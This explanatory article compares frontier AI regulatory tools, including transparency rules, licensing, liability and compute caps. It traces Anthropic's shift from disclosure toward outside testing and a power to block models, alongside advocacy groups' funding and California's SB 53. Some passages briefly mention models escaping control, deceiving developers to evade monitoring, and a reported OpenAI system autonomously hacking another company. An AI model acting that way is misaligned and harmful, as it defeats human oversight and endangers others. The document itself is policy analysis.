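# Transparency rules, licensing or liability: Anthropic and AI safety advocates on regulating frontier AI

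## The regulatory tools and the parties to the dispute

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, and lawmakers usually identify them by the amount of computing power used in training. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and many AI safety advocates both believe that such systems could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out destructive cyberattacks or escape human control. They disagree about what the law should require of developers. From 2024 to early 2026 Anthropic asked mainly for disclosure, while advocacy groups asked for permits, liability and, in some cases, a limit on how large a model anyone may train. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to stop a release. The debate since then has been about how strong that power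 should be.

### Four tools

Disclosure is the lightest of these tools. A transparency rule requires a developer to publish its safety framework, which explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. The developer also reports test results around the time it releases each new model, usually in a document called a system card, and tells the authorities about serious incidents when they happen. The developer still judges its own safety, and officials check at most whether the published account is complete and true. A company breaks the law if it publishes nothing, but not if it publishes a weak framework and follows it. Anthropic conceded this gap in *The case for targeted regulation* (2024), warning that firms "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices".

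Under licensing, building or releasing a covered model without a permit is unlawful. The permit can cover a company, a training run, or a single finished model, and the last of these is usually called pre-deployment approval. A regulator decides whether the model is safe enough, often with help from outside auditors. When the permit covers training, the law applies before the model exists, which matters to people who fear that a model could escape or be stolen while it is still inside the company.

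Liability applies after harm has occurred, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Under negligence, the claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the developer pays however careful it was. A developer that takes no precautions may face no legal consequences for years, so liability can prevent harm only if the prospect of paying damages makes developers more careful beforehand. Some bills add pre-harm enforcement, which lets officials seek penalties or a court order for unsafe conduct before anyone is hurt. California's SB 1047 met opposition partly because it included such a provision.

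Compute limits are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They take two forms. A compute threshold is the amount above which other duties begin, so a transparency law can include one. A compute cap is the most that anyone may use. Under a cap, nobody examines individual models, because lawmakers have decided in advance that anything bigger is too dangerous to build. A cap requires nothing more of developers who stay below it, and they may not exceed it whatever their test results.

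Real proposals combine these tools. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later. Under the revised version, which CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described in May 2025, private auditors would have to examine each frontier model, and a small government office could block deployment if an audit did not satisfy it. Groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage could sue. Wholesalers that sold 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report those sales. The reporting rule would let the government know who holds the chips, so that it could order a pause later, but would not cap sales. Green-Lowe kept liability alongside the permit because a regulator will never know everything a company knows about its own model, and a company with money at stake has a reason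 to use what it knows.

### Allowed unless blocked, forbidden until approved

Laws that let the government stop a dangerous model can differ in what happens when the government does nothing. If a developer may release a model unless an official blocks it, the developer chooses the release date, and the official has to notice the danger, assemble a case and act. If the agency is understaffed, slow or unwilling, the model goes out. If release requires approval, the same inaction prevents it. But a slow agency can then delay a harmless model for months, and a hostile official can damage a company simply by not signing the approval.

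American product law includes both approval before sale and sale unless blocked. A new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before anyone may sell it. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and start selling, and the government can order a recall afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), although the three do not share a default. He wrote that the release of a model which fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". That describes a power to block, but leaves open whether a model may go on sale while it is still being tested. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the company's leaked draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to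 stop a model, so sale would be allowed unless blocked. CAIP's bill also gives an office the power to block, but Green-Lowe writes of developers holding a permit to deploy, so it belongs with the approval regimes.

### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Daniela is the company's president. Several people around them come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI catastrophe among the most important problems.

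The closest tie is the marriage of Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who for years oversaw grants at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. When he left, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. The other ties are financial. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, both invested early in Anthropic.

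Tallinn and Moskovitz also fund some of the people who want much stricter laws than Anthropic does, so it is probably a mistake to infer a policy position from these connections.

### The advocacy groups and their funders

The groups want different things. CAIP, which four volunteers launched in June 2023, asked Congress for the system of audits and permits described above. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode, which grew out of a youth movement called Encode Justice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was writing about AI risk long before Anthropic existed, wants an international halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. So does PauseAI, a protest movement with local chapters. ControlAI, in London, lobbies legislators to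 prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, campaigns and makes its own grants. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), founded by former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, has sought measures closer to what Congress might pass, such as money for federal work on voluntary standards.

CAIP differed from the groups that want a halt partly for tactical reasons. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, if anyone could enact and enforce it. But when his staff raised a ban or a pause in congressional offices, they got blank stares and short meetings, so they asked for audits.

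The best evidence on funding is the public grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving. The table adds up the grants the fund recommended for five of the groups in its 2024 to 2026 rounds.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | none | none |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $2,621,000 | $772,000 | none |
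| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 | none |
| MIRI (own work only) | $54,000 | up to $1,607,000 | none |
| PauseAI Global | none | none | $1,497,000 |

All of this money is Tallinn's except $480,000 of the PauseAI grant, which is Moskovitz's. MIRI's 2025 figure is a matching pledge. Under the terms in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn promised to match outside donations up to that amount, so MIRI had to raise money from other donors first.

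The choice of label is partly a matter of taste, but "Tallinn's money" is a safer description than "effective altruist money." The same list includes grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organization, and to two conservative think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Family Studies.

It does not cover every group. The list has no grant to ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) or the Future of Life Institute in those three years. The Future of Life Institute appears on it as a donor, and most of its wealth came from a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, published by ARI, lists ARI's backers, which include Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals. ARI takes no money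 from for-profit corporations. ControlAI's funding is unclear. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written and unreliable reference site, traces the group to the AI company Conjecture and lists no major funder, which is too little to label ControlAI either way.

Some of the big effective altruist donors at first funded CAIP's campaign for licensing. Green-Lowe recalled donors in 2024 writing six-figure checks after a half-hour call. In 2025 the group's income fell by more than half. It applied to Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and got nothing from any of them. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, had about $150,000 in the bank, and closed later in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a recommended grant of $3 million over two years to ARI, whose requests were milder than CAIP's.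 That is $1.5 million a year, nearly CAIP's whole minimum budget.

The donors' reasons for saying no are less clear. Green-Lowe says they offered no specific criticism. Some told him that other projects looked more promising, some that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, and some that they had heard poor reports of CAIP. One reader of his appeal suspected a conflict of interest, because large funders hold shares in AI companies or are close to people who do, but was not confident this explained CAIP's trouble. Another reader, who works in government relations, pointed to press coverage that had made it risky for prominent donors to be seen supporting federal lobbying. CAIP also had problems of its own, including hasty hiring.

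The grant list fits poorly with the conflict-of-interest explanation. Tallinn held a stake in Anthropic and funded CAIP anyway, and by 2026 Moskovitz was giving to PauseAI, whose demands go well beyond CAIP's. A subtler version is still possible, in which foundation staff trust the companies more than CAIP did. But Open Philanthropy recommends grants that others pay for, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on the AI policy grants, wrote that Good Ventures did not think itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, and that his team took such projects to other donors. A refusal may therefore reflect the payer's limits more than anyone's opinion of licensing. The documents support a fairly narrow conclusion, that the largest effective altruist foundation turned down the group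 that asked Congress most openly for permits and backed a more moderate one.

Anthropic also funds advocacy. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has three affiliated political action committees. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (2026) found that Anthropic was the only donor the public could identify. By the end of June the group had raised $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, on the condition, as with the first gift, that none of it go toward influencing an election. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action and helps run it, is also president of ARI, although ARI itself refuses corporate money.

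### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
- September 2023: Anthropic adopts its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal put out a one-page plan for AI legislation that includes licensing.
- April 2024: CAIP publishes the first edition of its model bill.
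- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law.
- October 2024: Anthropic sets out its case for "targeted" regulation, with disclosure as the first element.
- May 2025: CAIP appeals to the public for money after its usual donors turn it down.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported.
- June 2026: Amodei writes that it is time to go beyond transparency, and Anthropic proposes mandatory third-party testing with a power to block models.
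- July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require outside evaluation of frontier developers.
- October 16, 2026: *Politico* publishes Anthropic's draft federal bill, and safety advocates attack it as too weak.

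## Anthropic's case for disclosure first, 2024 to early 2026

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months, or by April 2026. It had warned a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks within two or three years, through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It now thought those risks were substantially closer.

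Most of Anthropic's evidence came from capability tests. On SWE-bench, which tests models on real programming problems, the scores it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, while human experts scored 81.2%. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had also found that several models answered science questions about as well as experts with PhDs.

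Anthropic more or less acknowledged that a model could do well on an exam without being much help to a terrorist. It wrote that a frontier model still gave only a small advantage over existing software and internet tools for weapons work, though the advantage was growing rapidly. The case for acting quickly therefore rested on this trend, which seems to have continued for cyberattacks, at least by the company's own account. In June 2026 Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as evidence that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He still expected the biological risks to come later.

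### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

Anthropic wanted governments to build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds in advance and requires stricter security and safeguards when a model reaches one. Models below the thresholds do not face these extra requirements. Anthropic called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, because outsiders could not check whether a company was keeping its promises or what its tests had found.

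Anthropic proposed three elements for a law. One was transparency, which would require companies to publish a policy of this kind and risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with "some mechanism" for checking that the published statements were accurate.

The next element, incentives for better safety practice, took Anthropic's 2024 position slightly beyond disclosure. A regulator could identify the threats that every policy must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to the companies. Or it could specify the standards a policy must meet. A milder option was for officials to compare the policies and hold a company to account if its policy fell obviously below the best practice of the others. Anthropic did not know which would work best and insisted only that the mechanism be flexible. But under the first two options, a company could break the law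 by having an inadequate policy.

The last element, simplicity and focus, was partly about politics. Anthropic feared that the public would come to associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules, which would damage the cause. It wanted rules that greatly reduced risk at a small compliance cost. It also wanted them to apply to the model itself, since a general-purpose chatbot has no single use to regulate. Models with freely downloadable weights would be treated like any others unless tests showed they were more dangerous.

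The company said it was not wedded to any one design and was looking for something that enough of the interested parties could support.

### The July 2025 framework

By the following summer, Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Amodei called for federal transparency rules instead in a *New York Times* essay on June 5, 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A month later, Anthropic published a post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), with a two-page outline of a law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Anthropic intended the outline for use at the federal, state or international level.

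The law would apply to developers of the most capable models, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. The outline contains no figures, but in the post Anthropic gave two examples from its internal discussions: annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. The spending test would cover a laboratory building very large models before it had many customers. Anthropic wanted lawmakers to review the figures periodically and asked start-ups for their views on them.

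Each covered company would have to write and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic called a secure development framework. The document would identify the models it applied to and describe how the company planned to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It would also name a corporate officer responsible for compliance, set out how the company could change the framework, and explain how employees could raise concerns without retaliation. Before releasing a model, the company would have to confirm separately that it had put the framework into practice. The company would also have to keep old versions of the framework for at least five years.

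Companies would post the framework on their websites, along with a certification that they were complying with it. They would also publish a system card with each new model and with any substantial new capability added to an existing one. They could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, but they would have to briefly identify and justify each redaction.

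**False statements and whistleblowers.** The outline prohibits intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. Anthropic saw this partly as a protection for employees. Many existing whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The California working group behind SB 53 had noted this problem, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Once lying about compliance is illegal, an employee who reports the lie can claim existing whistleblower protections.

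The outline would let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations but does not specify the amounts. Companies would have thirty days to correct a violation.

This was a retreat on standards from the 2024 statement. A company would have to cover certain topics, but no official could reject its framework as too weak. The proposal dropped the idea that regulators might set standards, apart from a hope that light requirements would adapt as companies and governments came to agree on best practice. To check companies' statements, it now relied on self-certification backed by a penalty for lying.

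The outline has two other gaps. It includes no duty to report safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that act on their own against the intentions of their developers and users, but it leaves out people using a model to carry out cyberattacks. The second omission is odd because Anthropic had listed cyberattacks first among its evidence in 2024, and Amodei cited them as the danger in 2026 when he said disclosure was no longer enough.

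### The argument for waiting on standards

Anthropic avoided fixed standards mainly because methods of testing AI go out of date within months. By its own 2024 figures, the best models went from getting most GPQA questions wrong to nearly matching human experts in ten months. Congress can take several years to act, so a bill that named a particular test might become law after the test had stopped distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

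A test can also be the wrong one from the start. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act autonomously in ways that threatened humanity, but did not know the exact form the dangers would take or how best to test for and reduce them. He argued that a law written then could easily have created work of little value while missing the largest risks. He connected this with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot predict a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily, and with Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need.

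His best example is Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote that when the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter little will very likely take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks will be missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite a voluntary policy when this happens, but a legislature would have to amend a statute. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason.

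Amodei's account is useful because few people have tried to run such a policy. But it is a chief executive's recollection, and the 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement. It is evidence mainly against lists that are hard to change. An agency with authority to revise its standards every few months might avoid much of the trouble, and in 2024 Anthropic had been open to regulators setting standards. Amodei's experience supports requiring disclosure alone only if one also doubts that an agency would keep up or know enough to choose well. He raises the second doubt, but the footnote about Anthropic's policy contains no evidence for it.

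Disclosure was meant to give lawmakers knowledge they lacked. The International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, described an "evidence dilemma" that the Assembly committee quoted in its analysis. Lawmakers who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that are useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared. A transparency rule is attractive under this uncertainty because it imposes little burden if the risks never appear, and if they do, officials will have a record of what companies tested and found. Anthropic made this argument in July 2025, saying that people disagreed about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe and that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether to regulate further.

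The companies also know things about their models that nobody else does. The California working group compared the companies with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. If a law had forced tobacco companies to publish their research, governments might have acted sooner. The comparison supports the case for disclosure, but only if AI companies run the tests that would reveal problems and report the results honestly.

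Anthropic also wanted to spare small companies. A start-up nowhere near the frontier would otherwise have to divert scarce staff to paperwork about catastrophes its models cannot cause. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to size thresholds because small firms can also build powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also quoted the working group's warning against generic thresholds based on the developer. They were probably right, because a revenue cutoff relies on dangerous models coming from companies with high revenue, which becomes less likely as training gets cheaper.

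A more serious difficulty is timing, because disclosure first is a plan for two laws, and the second has to take effect before the harm occurs. Anthropic's eighteen months ended in April 2026, when the American frontier AI laws it could point to were state transparency laws. Two months later, Amodei wrote that policymakers' early steps lagged at least a year behind AI's progress. Someone who had wanted binding standards in 2024 could reply that the lag was predictable, and that fixing a clumsy law already in force might have been easier than passing a good one.

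Amodei's essay defends transparency in two ways. In one passage he calls it "the right approach at that time", because nobody knew enough to write anything stricter. In another he says that transparency laws, chip export controls and the collection of labor data were not enough, but had felt like all that was possible when most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. This second defence implies only that Congress was unwilling to pass a stricter law. The first implies that such a law would have been a mistake even if Congress had been willing, so only the first gives a safety advocate a reason to have asked for less. Both may be true, and Amodei does say that ignorance of the risks would have made good policy hard to design even with the will to act.

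### SB 53

California passed a disclosure law in 2025. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". On July 9, two days after Anthropic published its framework, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

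A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, described how the law divides the work between companies and public bodies. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the means to check their claims. The report argued that California should go beyond SB 53 and build a stronger system of outside evaluation. Its contributors are not entirely detached observers, because Cuéllar, who also contributed, has since joined Anthropic.

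The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The civil penalty and most of the duties fall on large developers. Because the law has no spending test like the one Anthropic suggested, a developer could spend billions of dollars on training and stay in the lighter tier until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

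Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition covers more than Anthropic's outline did, but it still seems to exclude attacks that a human hacker directs with a model's help.

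A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company:

- decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does when one has;
- uses outside evaluators;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally.

If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

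Some of these provisions went further than Anthropic's framework. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The whistleblower section lets safety staff report a specific and substantial public danger even if the company has broken no rule, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Companies get no grace period for correcting violations, though the business groups had asked for at least 60 days.

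SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law is meant to produce early evidence, but its definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that clearly requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

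Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer. A company can be penalized for failing to publish required documents, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. The penalty for breaking the framework changes the company's position most because it makes published promises enforceable, although the company still decides what to promise.

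Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments meant to satisfy opponents removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower section, so an outside tester who found something alarming would not have the same protection as an employee. A year later, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

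### Why Anthropic endorsed it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, and was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It preferred a federal law but thought AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had suffered from "prescriptive technical mandates". The new duties resembled what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing voluntarily, and the bill largely exempted small companies.

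Anthropic argued that competition made a law useful even if companies were already doing these things. As models became more powerful, a company that spent time on safety reports might lose ground to one that didn't, and each would be tempted to cut back. A legal duty prevents this by requiring every company above the threshold to keep disclosing. This is a good argument for making existing practice a legal minimum, and it holds even if the law makes no company safer than it already is. It is also an easy position for a company that already meets that minimum. But several groups that wanted stricter laws also supported the bill, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and CAIP, so Anthropic's support was little evidence that the bill served only the company.

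Anthropic wanted changes to SB 53. It worried that a threshold based on training compute would miss some powerful models, and it thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. SB 53 gives no agency that power, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

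Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that might exceed or otherwise differ from the legal requirements. The promises in the compliance framework are therefore the ones California can most clearly enforce. In the same post, Anthropic asked Congress for a national law similar to its July outline, still without mandatory outside testing.

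## Anthropic's 2026 proposals for outside testing and a power to block models

In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic began asking for more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI."

Claude Mythos Preview was his main evidence that transparency alone was no longer enough. He cited the danger of cyberattacks, and also took the model as proof that AI models now mattered to national strategy.

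Mythos Preview is good evidence about cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about biological weapons and autonomous AI, which Amodei expected to become serious dangers later. His earlier test was to wait until a risk had a definite shape, and only cyberattacks clearly met it. But his essay suggests a reason not to wait for the others. AI might need only another year or two to become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Congress can take longer than that to pass a law, so a legislature that waited for each danger to appear would be late for most of them.

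Amodei proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier models would go through technical testing and auditing, as airplanes do. But Anthropic's proposal has no equivalent of the FAA's design certificate. The FAA has to certify a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, so a manufacturer has to wait until the agency responds.

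He expected that even these rules might not be enough for long. If the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes, governments may need more aggressive measures. He gave the example of biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He thought it was too early for such measures.

### Which developers the framework covers

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, which it released alongside the essay. The company wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and said it was more confident about some parts than others.

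The framework would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic thought dangerous models might become cheaper to train, in which case lawmakers could add a threshold based on what a model can do.

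Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $300 million a year, all from AI, and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and development. The table applies three sets of thresholds to this company. Anthropic's July 2025 outline contained no figures, so its column uses the examples in the accompanying post and assumes any compute threshold would have been low enough to cover this model.

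| The company | July 2025 examples | SB 53 | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: 4 × 10^25 FLOP | no figure | below 10^26 | above 10^25 |
| Revenue: $300 million | above $100 million | below $500 million | below $500 million |
| Research spending: $1.5 billion | above $1 billion | no such test | above $1 billion |
| Result | covered | not covered | covered |

California's SB 53 does not cover this company because it trained its model with too little computing power. If the company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its next model, it would become a frontier developer under the law, but its revenue would keep it in the lighter tier, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. The June 2026 proposal would apply to the company in full in either case.

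Anthropic narrowed the coverage in one respect by raising the revenue threshold fivefold, to the figure that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use. A company that spends $800 million on research and has revenue between the old and new thresholds would be covered by the July 2025 example but not by the 2026 framework. The framework also counts only revenue from AI, whereas California counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such revenue cutoffs spare them the work of compliance.

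### What developers would test and publish

Covered developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, models escaping human control, and models automating research and development. Automated research is on the list because it could accelerate or amplify the other dangers. Since its 2025 outline, Anthropic has added cyberattacks to the list and removed chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It still recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which includes those weapons.

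Much of the disclosure section, including the safety framework and the certification of compliance, resembles the 2025 outline. Developers would have to publish a system card only for a model materially more capable than their earlier ones or with materially weaker safeguards. The main addition is a public risk report at least every six months. It would describe what the developer's models can do in each risk category, how someone could use them to cause a catastrophe, and how much risk remains after the safeguards. It would also cover models the developer uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

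Under Anthropic's standard for these reports, a reader of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and judge the level of risk much as someone who had seen everything would. Members of the public cannot check whether a report meets this standard, because they do not know what the company left out. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz later doubted, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

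Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights would count even if it hurt nobody, which would close a gap in SB 53. Loss of control would still count only if it caused death or bodily injury, which is a high bar. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) recounted that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. If nobody was injured, OpenAI would probably not have had to report such an attack unless the system had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

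### Independent evaluation and security

Within six months after the law was enacted, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the staff it assigned to the review could not have major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions.

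The evaluator would then publish a review of the latest risk report, covering whether the report contained enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous and whether the company had redacted anything it should have disclosed. Above all, the evaluator would have to state whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information, but the company generally could not restrict anything else the evaluator published, including complaints about how the company had treated it during the review.

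Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet enough mature organizations to do this work. It also worried that developers would shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Governments or a common industry fund could pay evaluators, so that none depended on the company it was judging. These are suggestions, and the basic requirement would let a developer choose its own evaluator. Anthropic hoped that a government agency would eventually be able to do the evaluations itself, alongside private evaluators or in place of them.

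The security duties are broad and mostly have no numerical standards. A developer would need a program to protect its model weights, training systems and internal processes from outsiders and its own staff, with stronger protection where a theft would do more damage. It would regularly hire or assign people to attack its defenses, and would tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and what progress it had made in fixing them. The government would set up channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a copy. Evaluators with access to models whose safeguards had been removed would need correspondingly strong security.

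### Penalties and the power to block

Some enforcement provisions would apply whatever else lawmakers chose. The agency could seek civil penalties from a developer that failed to carry out a required evaluation, publish a safety framework or report an incident. Anthropic gave no amounts, but the penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. The law would also prohibit materially misleading statements about compliance and protect employees and contractors who reported problems. The final version of SB 53 did not extend that protection to contractors.

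Anthropic was more tentative about how to stop a dangerous model. It wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" deployment, but that there was much room for debate about the method. It therefore set out possible approaches and left the choice to lawmakers. In the approach it described, an agency would read the system cards, risk reports and independent evaluations and look for any of four violations:

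- The developer did not complete and publish a required document or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a sound evaluation.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards in place.

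If the agency found a violation, it could pursue a fine for deploying a model with inadequately controlled risks. It could also seek to bar the company from deploying further covered models until the company corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict access to a model already in use.

This power to block models would work fairly slowly. For example, a developer could publish a risk report in January, which an independent evaluator reviews, and then release a much more capable model in March with a system card describing the developer's own tests. The framework does not require an outside evaluation of the new model, or the agency's permission, before the release. The next risk report would be due in July. If the evaluator then concluded that the model was dangerous, customers would have been using it for at least four months before the agency could act on that finding.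 Lawmakers could fill this gap by requiring an outside evaluation before each release, and Amodei's essay mentions "pre-release testing of models" as a policy with broad appeal. But the framework only requires developers to engage evaluators "regularly".

Anthropic also listed safeguards to keep the agency from abusing its power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue instead of issuing orders itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a court could hear the case quickly, or a temporary restriction could take effect and then lapse unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies in an expedited court review. Amodei wanted such protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

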